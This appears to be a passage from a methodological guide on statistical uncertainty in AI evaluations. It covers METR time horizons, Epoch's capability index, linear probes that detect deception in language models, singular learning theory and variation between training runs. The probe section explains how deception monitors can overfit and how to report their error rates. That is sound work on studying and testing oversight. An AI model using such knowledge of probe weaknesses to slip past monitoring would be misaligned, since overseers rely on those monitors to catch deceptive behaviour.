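About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so they might have been in an AI's training data. Leaving them out usually changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0–50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates of 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR knew from other evidence that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems like these. METR concluded that the gain was probably real and that a few tasks can have a very large effect on a horizon.

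The human times are another source of error. METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest AIs.

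One rough check is to cap all task lengths at eight hours, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other check METR used, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), works backwards from the effect of extra noise:

1. Add random error to the task lengths. The variance of this error is *λ* times the variance that the lengths are already thought to contain.
2. Refit the curve on 200 such data sets for each value of *λ*.
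3. Fit the formula (horizon with added noise) / (observed horizon) = e^(*γλ*) and find *γ*.
4. Set *λ* to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the observed one times e^(−*γ*).

For Opus 4.6, the correction is −36%, because doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 56% on the fitted trend, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. Dividing by 1.56 extrapolates to a noise level that nobody has observed. Doubling the noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others, so METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to −60%.

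| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published fit | 12.0 hours |
| Common steepness | about 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| SIMEX correction | 7.6 hours |
| SIMEX correction, private tasks only | 5.3 hours |

All of these estimates are inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, which METR finds somewhat reassuring. But the alternatives are all lower than 12 hours, and the interval comes from the 12-hour fit. An evaluator who preferred the last row would need a new interval around 5.3 hours, and its lower end would probably be well below 5.

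Another correction raises the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) took these attempts into account, which makes tasks look longer, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's human testers were all faster or all slower than the intended professional by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

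In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this kind of error is likely because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that top engineers would have been faster. Resampling can't correct for this, since every resample uses the same people's times.

### Four growth curves and the 80% dispute

A second curve, drawn through the horizons of successive AIs, has the same problem. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon over time, which means that the horizon doubles at a constant rate. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tested this with a Bayesian item response model, which explains each success by

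ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates strong AIs from weak ones. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length can be very different. An AI's ability depends on its release date, and Moss tried four shapes for the growth in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

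All four curves fitted about equally well, each with an average squared prediction error of 0.067, but their forecasts were far apart. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually reach any horizon. A METR researcher objected that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes. Moss added the older AIs, and the four curves still fitted almost equally well.

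Forecasts that depend on the curve's shape therefore depend mostly on the forecaster's prior. METR's note gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model includes a parameter for how much growth speeds up. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on it.

Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by a factor of about ten. The argument starts from the wide variation in difficulty among tasks of similar length. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. METR's results also show wide variation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

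Because of this spread, an 80% horizon can mean either the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its success rate averages 80% across all tasks. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, 95% on an easier one and 47% on a harder one. If the three kinds are equally common, its success rate on a random task of that length is only 74%, so it needs shorter tasks to average 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

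Moss had assumed that METR's figure was for typical tasks. METR staff replied that it is closer to the figure for random tasks, because METR fits the curve to results on both easy and hard tasks, and the spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower. Moss then withdrew the typical-task description. A statistician working with METR had built a similar Bayesian model using the random-task definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs.

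Part of the disagreement probably comes from the human times. Moss's model treats them as exact, so a task that METR wrongly recorded as short looks unusually hard, which inflates the spread in difficulty. Moss acknowledges that the times need modelling and that the credible intervals are too narrow without it. METR's SIMEX analysis and most of its alternative curves also suggest that the published 80% horizons are too low, so the claim that they are overstated tenfold looks doubtful. The dispute matters less for forecasts, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year at one doubling every four months.

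The present data are not sufficient to estimate horizons at higher reliability. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, which is close to the 299 answers without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98% and every AI's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

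Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for an AI by the same amount. In the simpler of their two models, the chance that AI *j* succeeds follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *αⱼ* − *β f*(log₂ *t*)

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and it can rise or stay flat but not fall as tasks get longer. All AIs share the same spline, whereas METR had tried a separate one for each AI, which leaves much less data to determine each shape. The second model, which allows for correlated runs, uses the same kind of spline.

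On METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, *f* was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improves much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three sets of weights. Both of their models did better than the logistic curve with a common steepness on all 12, and that curve did better than METR's usual curve on 11. The advantage of their models came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for it comes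 from pooling the AIs.

Some of the new 50% horizons for AIs in that range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. In its March analysis, METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed inside the intervals, but its examples focused on Opus 4.6, whose interval is so wide that almost any alternative would fall inside it. The older AIs have much narrower published intervals, and the straight-line assumption is least accurate for them. For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly coincide with the logistic one.

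They also plotted the ability parameter *αⱼ*, rescaled to match METR's units. It followed METR's published horizons with an *R*² of 0.996, more closely than their own horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well, even where they are a poor estimate of how long humans need for tasks that an AI completes half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would make horizons jump without much change in ability, and a steep one would make progress look slower than it is.

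### The trend and the single estimate

Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real with intervals this wide. METR largely agrees about single estimates, and writes in its note on limitations that it makes little sense to care whether an AI is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR thinks the long-run growth rate matters most, and that horizons spread over several orders of magnitude can determine that rate even if each one is imprecise.

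An error in one model's horizon affects the estimated doubling time less over a long period than over a short one. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the 1.1 suite, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. If the Opus 4.5 figure were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would be 4.3 or 5.8 months. GPT-5, released three and a half months before Opus 4.5, has a horizon of 214 minutes. Between those two models the doubling time is six months, and the same error would either reduce it to just over two months or leave no growth at all.

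Overlapping intervals also make neighbouring AIs look harder to tell apart than they are. METR resamples the tasks independently for each AI, but all the AIs attempt largely the same tasks, so an unlucky selection tends to move their horizons together. Refitting the curves for two AIs on the same resampled tasks and taking the ratio of their horizons each time would give an interval for the comparison. METR says such intervals are somewhat narrower, for the same reason that paired comparisons of two chatbots are.

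The trend is also fairly resistant to errors in human task times. If every task took humans twice as long as recorded, all the horizons would double and the growth rate wouldn't change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although the horizons changed a great deal.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect. The switch to the 1.1 suite left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest AIs. But the switch cut the estimate from 165 days to 131 for AIs released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Claims about growth over shorter periods therefore depend more on which tasks METR included.

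Errors that grow with task length would bias the trend itself. METR's note credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague, with pointing out that most long tasks have no recorded human completion times, so if METR consistently misjudges their length, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The recorded times would then be too short for the tasks that only recent AIs can solve, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. Testing this requires data on which engineer attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

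## Fits with hundreds of parameters: capability indices and probes

METR's curve has two parameters for each AI, and every extra task makes the estimates of both more precise. A capability index places many AIs and benchmarks on one scale, so each new AI adds a parameter as well as scores, and each new benchmark adds at least one more parameter. The data can grow tenfold while the number of scores per parameter stays the same. This is a problem for local intervals and the 1.92 cut-off, because the theory behind both (including Wilks's theorem) assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.

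### The two-parameter item response model

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an item response model similar to Moss's, but treats each benchmark as one item. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

Here *C_m* is the model's capability, and the benchmark's two parameters are its difficulty *D_b* and its slope *α_b*, which Moss calls discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

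Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, the slope is 0.08, and it needs about 35. An error of 3 percentage points in a score near 50% therefore shifts the implied capability by about 0.6 points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. For a model that scores 95% on ARC-AGI, an error of the same size shifts it by about 2.4 points if the error is downward and 4.5 if it is upward. Scores on benchmarks that are too easy or too hard for a model therefore provide little information about its capability.

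The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The likelihood is exactly flat in these two directions, so the model is structurally non-identifiable until the evaluator fixes the scale by convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which introduced the method, gave WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the zero point is arbitrary.

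### How reference points move uncertainty

Epoch rescales every posterior draw so that the two reference models score exactly 130 and 150. Their published scores therefore have no uncertainty, even though their benchmark results are as noisy as other models'. The rescaling moves that uncertainty to the other models' scores.

Suppose the raw capabilities of the two reference models are 0 and 2, a third model's is 3, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1. The third model's ECI is 130 + 20 × 3/2, or 160. If the reference values were exact, its standard error would be 1.0 ECI points. The delta method, which also counts the errors in the reference models, gives 1.9. In general, if *r* is a model's position on the scale, with 0 at the first reference model and 1 at the second, the standard error here is √(1 + (1 − *r*)² + *r*²) points:

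| Model's ECI | Standard error if the references were exact | Standard error with their errors included |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 160 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 170 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 180 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The intervals widen above an ECI score of 150 even if every model takes equally informative tests. Much of the uncertainty at 180 comes from not knowing exactly how large one ECI point is, and this affects the scores of all the strongest models together.

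### When more data doesn't help

In 1948, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that maximum likelihood estimates can converge to the wrong value when the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose two graders mark each of *n* answers, and the evaluator wants to estimate *σ*², the variance of their grading errors. The fit must also estimate each answer's true quality, which statisticians call an incidental parameter, from only two marks.

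If the marks are 6 and 8, the best estimate of the quality is 7, and both marks are 1 away from it. The average squared deviation is 1, a quarter of the squared difference between the marks. That difference has a variance of 2*σ*², so the expected average squared deviation is *σ*²/2. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of these squared deviations over all the answers. With more answers, the estimate becomes very precise, but it converges to half the true variance.

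A profile-likelihood interval has the same problem. When the estimate is half the true variance, the log-likelihood at the true value is *n*(ln 2 − ½), or 0.193*n*, below the peak. With ten answers the drop is 1.93, which puts the true value just outside the 95% interval, and with 100 answers the drop is 19. Dividing by the number of answers instead of the number of marks corrects the estimate in this example. A Bayesian fit that averages over each answer's possible quality, with a flat prior, makes the same correction.

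Item response models can have this problem too. Suppose many AIs each attempt the same two tasks once, and both tasks have a slope of 1. Only AIs that pass exactly one task help compare the difficulties. If 73% of these pass the first task, the true difference in difficulty is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1.0. But a fit with a separate capability for every AI estimates each of these AIs' capabilities as midway between the two difficulties. The predicted chance of passing the first task then depends on only half the difference, so the fitted difference must be 2.0 to match the 73%. Giving each AI more tasks would shrink this error, but testing more AIs would not.

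Capability indices have more data per parameter than this, but not much more. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to fit parameters for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fixing the scale leaves 253 free parameters, with about five scores for each. Adding a 180th model with five scores would do little to improve the estimates for the other 179.

### What Epoch's intervals include

Ho and colleagues fitted their model by least squares, with a penalty on large parameter values. To get error bars, they moved one model's capability until the total loss rose by 5%. They did not state the bars' coverage. If the scores had independent, normally distributed errors, a 5% rise over 1,324 scores would correspond to a drop of about 32 in the log-likelihood, and the bars would be roughly four times as wide as 95% intervals. A model's bar would also widen whenever Epoch added other models, because the total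 loss would be larger and each capability could move further before raising it by 5%.

Epoch AI later published ranges that look narrower. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed the method to better justify the uncertainty and to allow direct comparisons between models.

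The current version of Epoch's index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes in one posterior. It uses wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, and partially pools slopes and noise levels across benchmarks. A model qualifies only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%. Epoch reports the posterior mean and a 90% credible interval, which is about a sixth narrower than a 95% interval. The parameters are so strongly correlated that the default sampler needs about 12,000 draws per chain, so Epoch runs a short pilot to learn the correlations. It accepts a fit only if R-hat is at most 1.01 for every parameter.

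The interval depends on several assumptions that the posterior doesn't test:

- The model treats a score's deviation from the curve as independent of the other deviations. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a model is unusually good at coding, five coding benchmarks will all overstate its general capability, and the interval will be too narrow.
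- The choice of benchmarks sets their weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, although the questions and answers are the same.
- Some scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones or optimise their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of selective reporting, but a credible interval can't show how much bias remains.

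Because Epoch fits everything jointly, a model's ECI can also change when other models get new scores. A report that quotes an ECI should therefore give the date of the fit.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) tests whether one number is enough to describe an AI's capabilities. It gives each AI four abilities and includes groups of humans as test-takers. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. To fix this, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as able as less expert people on every skill, and that new releases in a model family tend to be better than earlier ones. The resulting model predicted omitted scores much better than a single index did.

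Even so, four of its ten runs ended at a second solution that fit the scores equally well. In the solution the other six reached, the best AIs have probably passed the average human on abstract puzzles, but in the second they haven't. The headline forecasts use only those six runs, so their intervals don't reflect this disagreement. The appendix gives the forecasts from the other four.

### Capability in human time

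In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fix the scale with human task times instead of two reference models. They apply the two-parameter model to individual tasks, using outcomes for 51% of possible AI–task pairs, and fit it by Markov chain Monte Carlo with hierarchical priors. They then fit a straight line relating the METR tasks' estimated difficulties to the logarithms of their human completion times. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. They use this line to convert an AI's capability into a time horizon and to predict human times for tasks nobody has timed.

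An interval for such a horizon has to include uncertainty in the AI's capability, in the line, and in the human times the line is based on. An error of half a unit in capability alone changes the horizon by a factor of 1.5. Taking capability from the posterior but treating the line as exact would make the interval too narrow.

The input data also leave out some variation. Liu and colleagues count METR's repeated attempts at a task as one success if at least half of them succeeded, so an AI that passes four times in eight is counted the same as one that always passes. They also exclude the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, that no AI solved. Without a prior, the maximum-likelihood difficulty of such a task is infinite, because raising the estimated difficulty always improves the fit when every AI failed.

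Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method for METR's capability index, the MCI, in an appendix to their November 2026 update. As with the ECI, the meaning of an interval on the MCI depends on what fixes the scale and which results the model treats as independent. Nguyen and Fithian kept human time as the unit in their own item response fit, and they recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons.

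### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, though readers often conclude otherwise. This is true even if the errors are independent. If two estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 is enough for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero.

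In a joint fit the errors are also correlated. In the example with two reference models, suppose a fourth model has a raw capability of 3.4, again with a standard error of 0.1. Its ECI is 164, compared with 160 for the third model:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third model | 160 | 156.9 to 163.1 |
| Fourth model | 164 | 160.6 to 167.4 |
| Difference, treating the ECI errors as independent | 4 | −0.6 to 8.6 |
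| Difference, calculated correctly | 4 | 1.6 to 6.4 |

The two models' intervals overlap, but an error in either reference model moves both ECIs in the same direction, so most of it cancels in the difference. Errors in benchmark difficulty can cancel in the same way if both models were tested on the same benchmarks. Combining the intervals as if they were independent ignores this cancellation and suggests that the third model might be better. For models on opposite sides of the reference points, an error in the unit moves their ECIs in opposite directions, so the interval for the gap is wider than the independent calculation gives.

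With a Bayesian fit, the evaluator can get the correct interval for the difference between two estimates by calculating that difference in every posterior draw. Readers can't reconstruct this interval from the two estimates' published intervals, so developers of an index should publish the draws or the intervals for important comparisons.

The draws are also useful when capability is an input to another calculation. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the price of AI services for their quality, computes its price index once for each draw of the capabilities. It combines the results using Rubin's rules, which add the variation between draws to the average uncertainty within draws.

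Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores on a capability index and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. When they tested their detection method on simulated histories with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### Linear probes and inflated coefficients

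A linear probe can have far more parameters than a capability index. It is a simple classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while it processes text. To build a probe for deception, an evaluator collects honest and deceptive texts, records *k* activations for each one and fits a logistic regression:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_k x_k*

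Here *p* is the chance that the text is deceptive, the *x*'s are activations and the *w*'s are fitted coefficients. A single layer of a large language model often has thousands of activations, and labelled examples of deception are scarce, so the number of coefficients may be a large fraction of the number of texts.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, examined this situation with simulated data. They used 4,000 observations and 800 features, which meets a common rule of thumb of at least five observations per feature. The classical theory failed in three ways:

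| | Classical theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fitted coefficient, relative to its true value | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard error of a coefficient whose true value is zero | 2.66 | 4.75 |
| False alarms from a 5% likelihood-ratio test | 5% | 10.8% |
| False alarms from a 0.01% likelihood-ratio test | 0.01% | 0.14% |

With 800 adjustable coefficients, the model fits accidental patterns in the labels, which makes the two classes look further apart than they are. An interval of ±1.96 × 2.66 around the estimate would contain a true value of zero only about 73% of the time. The software's own standard errors varied from sample to sample but stayed below 4.5.

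The inflation also makes predictions overconfident. If an observation has a 90% chance of belonging to a class, multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 raises that to 96%. Errors in the coefficients add a random scatter of about 2.1 to the log-odds, so a third of fits would give a probability below 76% or above 99.6%.

For the likelihood-ratio test, a false-alarm rate of 10.8% implies that the correct 95% cut-off is a log-likelihood drop of about 2.85 instead of 1.92. Collecting more data doesn't bring the cut-off back to 1.92 if the number of features grows in proportion. With ten observations per feature, the cut-off is still about 2.24 and the coefficients are 17% too large.

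Sur and Candès derived corrections that depend on the true coefficients only through the overall strength of the signal. In a simulation with 8,000 observations and 800 features, the corrected 5% test gave false alarms 5.0% of the time. Their theory assumes independent, normally distributed features. The corrections also worked on simulated genetic data, where each feature took one of three values, but those features were independent too. Activations in a neural network are usually correlated, so an evaluator can't simply divide a probe's coefficients by 1.5.

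### Perfect separation and regularisation

With enough activations, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. Suppose a probe uses one activation, which is 1 and 2 for two honest texts and 3 and 4 for two deceptive ones. A boundary at 2.5 separates them perfectly. A larger coefficient *w* then always improves the fit, just as a steeper curve does when an AI passes all its one-hour tasks. The log-likelihood is −0.72 at *w* = 2 and −0.01 at *w* = 10, and it approaches zero without reaching a peak. The values of *w* with a log-likelihood within 1.92 of zero run from 0.5 to infinity.

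In large data sets, separation becomes almost certain once the number of features passes a threshold. Sur and Candès put that threshold at half the number of observations when the labels are unrelated to the features, and lower when there is a real signal. A probe with 4,096 activations as features could almost certainly separate 7,500 texts labelled by coin toss, if those activations behaved like the features Sur and Candès simulated. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything related to deception.

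Most probes use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, which guarantees a finite estimate. In the example with four texts, subtracting *w*²/2 from the log-likelihood gives an estimate of 0.96 for *w*. A penalty one hundredth as strong gives 5.7. The estimate therefore depends on the penalty the evaluator chose, and the texts alone put no upper limit on *w*.

The curvature at the first estimate gives a local interval of −0.5 to 2.4. This is approximately a 95% credible interval if the prior for *w* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It isn't guaranteed 95% coverage as a confidence interval, because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. Every bootstrap refit has the same bias, as with METR's penalty. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation may improve predictions, but it doesn't remove the bias from individual coefficients.

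Correlated activations make a single coefficient even harder to interpret. If two activations are almost identical, the data determine the sum of their coefficients but barely constrain how it is divided. The usual squared penalty splits the sum evenly. Another penalty may give nearly all of it to one activation, although the two resulting probes make almost the same predictions.

### Reporting a probe's held-out performance

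A probe can be useful even when none of its coefficients has a trustworthy interval. Once the evaluator freezes the probe and tests it on new texts, its coefficients are fixed and known. The estimand is then the share of deceptive texts that this probe detects, and the result is a score like any other pass rate.

Suppose the probe detects 360 of 400 deceptive texts, or 90%. The ordinary Wilson interval is 86.7% to 92.6%. If the texts come from 40 scenarios with ten variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 400 texts carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 83% to 94%. Resampling whole scenarios would also give an interval, without assuming a value for the correlation.

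The test scenarios must not appear in the training data, even reworded, or the probe may detect the scenario instead of the deception. The evaluator also has to choose the layer, the penalty and the alarm threshold before looking at the test results. Picking the best of 50 probes on the test set would favour a probe that scored well there by chance, and the interval wouldn't account for that selection.

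Evaluators should report the detection rate with the false-alarm rate on honest texts at the same threshold. If the probe flags none of 1,000 independent honest texts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the false-alarm rate. A system that handles a million honest texts a day could still produce up to 3,000 false alarms daily at that rate. Both intervals apply to this trained probe and to scenarios like those in the test. To support a claim about the training method, an evaluator should train several probes on fresh sets of scenarios and report how much their held-out results vary.

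## Networks with billions of weights

A language model is also fitted to data. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the weights to make a huge body of text as probable as possible, so each weight is roughly a maximum-likelihood estimate. But an interval for a single weight would mean almost nothing, and safety claims are about behaviour. Evaluators can put intervals on behaviour, but the right interval depends on whether the claim is about one trained model or the method that produced it.

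### Why single weights have no useful interval

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by *w* and then by *v*, so its output is *vwx*, and the training data show that the output should be 6*x*. The weights *w* = 2 and *v* = 3 fit perfectly, but so do 1 and 6, or −2 and −3, because the data determine only the product *vw*.

If the loss is ½(*vw* − 6)², its Hessian at *w* = 2 and *v* = 3 is

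| | *w* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 9 | 6 |
| *v* | 6 | 4 |

The determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0, so the matrix has no inverse and the local method gives no standard errors. Setting *v* = 6/*w* restores the perfect fit for any nonzero *w*, so the profile likelihood for *w* is flat and *w* is structurally non-identifiable.

Real networks have a great deal of this redundancy. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 4,096 units therefore has more than 10^13,000 equivalent orderings, and another training run could put the same computation in a different unit. Many networks also use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so each of these units adds a flat direction.

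Wilks's theorem also fails, because it requires identifiable parameters. For the two-weight network, the usual cut-off for a joint 95% region would be a drop in log-likelihood of 3.00. But the fit has only one adjustable quantity, the product of the weights, so the correct cut-off is 1.92, and using 3.00 gives 98.6% coverage. In a large network nobody can count the adjustable quantities this way. Their number can differ from one set of weights to another, and twice the drop in log-likelihood may not follow a chi-squared distribution.

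### What replaces the parameter count

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models like these. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and its expected information matrix is invertible everywhere. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

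The theory measures *V*(*ε*), the volume of weights near the best ones whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. In a regular model with *d* parameters, *V* shrinks in proportion to *ε*^(*d*/2) as *ε* gets smaller. In a singular model, it shrinks in proportion to *ε*^*λ*, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where *λ* is called the learning coefficient.

Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², *λ* is 1, which equals *d*/2, and making *ε* 16 times smaller makes the area where the loss is below *ε* 16 times smaller. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, *λ* is ¼, and the same change only halves the area. The network with output *vwx* has a *λ* of ½, which is the value of *d*/2 for a single parameter.

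In Bayesian model comparison, *λ* takes the place of half the parameter count. With *n* observations, the negative logarithm of the data's average probability under the prior is approximately

*n* × (lowest average loss) + *λ* ln *n*

For a regular model, *λ* in this formula would be *d*/2. The coefficient describes the complexity of a solution, but it does not give an interval for any of the network's behavior, such as how often it answers harmfully.

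Exact values of *λ* are known for only a few kinds of network. For others, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones and calculate

*λ̂* = (*n* / ln *n*) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained network)

With a million training examples and a difference of 0.01, the estimate is about 724. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data, while a penalty pulls it back towards the trained weights. The estimates were accurate for purely linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the correct values are known from theory. The correct value was not known for an ordinary image classifier, so Lau and colleagues compared networks that differed in one training setting.

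The estimate of *λ* depends on the sampler's settings. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that someone has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge. Researchers should therefore publish the settings, as *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) does in a table. An error bar from several sampling chains covers only noise in the sampler, and another training run could have a different *λ*.

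### Claims about a model and claims about a training method

The claim "This released model answers 2.4% of such requests harmfully" is about one fixed set of weights. The weights contribute no uncertainty, as with a frozen probe, so the interval needs to cover only variation over items and attempts, plus any grader error.

"Our safety training produces models that rarely answer harmfully" is a claim about every model the method could produce. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, both usually set by a number called the seed. Each run is one draw from the possible models, and a single run can't show how much they vary.

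Suppose a developer repeats the training five times and tests each model on 10,000 fresh requests. The rates of harmful answers are 3.1%, 4.6%, 2.4%, 5.8% and 4.1%, which average 4.0%. Their standard deviation is 1.32 percentage points, so the standard error of the average is 1.32/√5, or 0.59 percentage points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 (from Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96.

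| Claim | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The third model's rate | 2.4% | 2.1% to 2.7% |
| The method's average rate, from the five runs | 4.0% | 2.4% to 5.6% |
| The same, wrongly treating all 50,000 answers as independent | 4.0% | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| The rate of the next model trained this way | 4.0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The last row is a prediction interval, which is wider because it includes the random variation in the next run as well as the error in the average. It is the relevant interval if the developer plans to retrain the model before release.

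Testing each run on 10,000 requests doesn't make up for having only five runs. Random sampling of requests gives each rate a standard error of about 0.2 points, which accounts for only 2% of the variance between the five results. Even with unlimited requests, the interval for the method would be about 2.4% to 5.6%. Twenty runs with 500 requests each would narrow it from ±1.6 to about ±0.7 points and use a fifth as many requests in total, though the extra training would usually cost far more than the savings on requests.

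If all five models answer the same requests, as is common, the spread between the models doesn't include random variation from the developer's choice of requests. An interval for a wider population of requests has to add this variation separately.

To detect a difference *δ* between two training methods with 80% probability, a developer needs about 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)² runs of each by the usual sample-size formula, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula with a *σ* of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The guide warns against using the variation between prompts within one evaluation as *σ*, because the two measure different things.

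### How much training runs differ

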